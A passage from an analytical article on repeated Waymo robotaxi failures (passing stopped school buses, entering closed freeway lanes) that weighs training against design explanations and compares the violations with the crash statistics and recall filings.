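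But these problems kept coming back, whereas a heavy tail should produce a log full of problems that appear only once. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations in seven weeks. Seven cars entering roadworks on the same day should perhaps count as one occurrence, but closed lanes also caused trouble on several other days. Waymo had found this weakness by April and was still working on it in November.

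A training failure would mean the models had not learned to recognise what was in front of the cars. This fits Phoenix, where the cars missed the closure signs, and part of what happened in the Bay Area. It may also fit the school bus cases. A model that had learned to expect a bus with its stop arm out to stay still would have been unlikely to predict that the bus was trying to move. Waymo said only that it had changed its method of prediction, which could mean new training data, a new model or new hand-written code.

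The evidence for a design failure is stronger for the original school-bus fault. The car recognised the bus and stopped, but then a feature meant to help buses overrode the rule to wait. Both rules are sensible, but somebody had to decide which should take priority. Similarly, in the flood, the car detected the water but the software still continued, and in some freeway incidents the software prioritised other hazards over the roadworks. The question to the remote assistant in Austin was also a design choice. With no second check, one mistaken "No" was enough to set a stationary car moving past a bus full of children.

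More examples of school buses might not have fixed this fault. A simulated test could have caught it before the August release if it had included a stopped bus that the new software predicted would pull away. To include that case, engineers would have had to suspect that a change in prediction could affect a rule about giving way, and a large system has many pairs of parts that could interact like this. A design based on priorities therefore has its own long tail of situations in which two reasonable rules conflict.

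Engineers can separate the explanations by replaying an incident in a simulator and giving the planner the correct facts, such as which lanes are closed. If the car then stays out of the closed lane, the original error was in recognition. If it still drives in, the error was in how the system chooses its path. PlanT 2.0 made this second kind of error when it hit obstacles whose exact positions it had received. Waymo can run this test on its own recordings. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the cause of the school-bus incidents after the update.

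### Few crashes and repeated failures

Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times in a few months. Yet over 21 million miles in the city, Waymo had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no crash with a serious injury, where human drivers would have had between three and four. These findings are compatible because a car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody. Most of the time no child is in its path, and its sensors still detect one who is. The same car avoids other crashes because it is never drunk, tired or distracted. Crash statistics reflect that advantage but leave out almost all of the illegal passes.

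The freeway incidents would barely affect the average either. Between April and November 2026, there were 24 known cases of cars entering closed lanes. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of a serious crash, we would expect about a quarter of one crash, compared with the 55 that Waymo estimates it avoided on city streets. The risk is more significant for the people working in those lanes. Eleven of the cases came within 40 days, a pace of about 100 a year, which on the same assumption would mean about one serious crash a year at a roadworks site.

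Nobody knows whether 1 percent is right. Waymo stresses that none of these cases led to a collision or an injury, but by the rule of three, 24 cases without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is probably below about 12 percent per case. Even that estimate assumes the cases are independent, and many happened on the same day in the same area.

Waymo describes its recalls as a standard part of improving the system for harder driving, and points out that it filed them voluntarily. It can fairly add that it keeps records no human driver keeps and can correct a fault in thousands of cars within two weeks. It can also fairly say that taking its cars off city streets over the school bus violations would have returned more people to human drivers, who crash more often. On 12 January in Austin, five other drivers broke the same school bus law within moments.

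Critics can make their case without disputing the crash rates. Laws on school buses and roadworks exist so that the safety of children and workers doesn't depend on every driver's reactions, so breaking them is dangerous even when nobody gets hurt. A faulty software release also puts the same mistake in every car. And Waymo twice told the regulator that it had updated its cars, only for the same kinds of incident to happen again.

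Waymo's strongest argument is that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers on city streets. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, so Waymo can't use that figure to answer California's order. For school buses, the most useful comparison would be between the shares of stopped buses that Waymos and human drivers pass illegally. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the company left the rates out of its filing.
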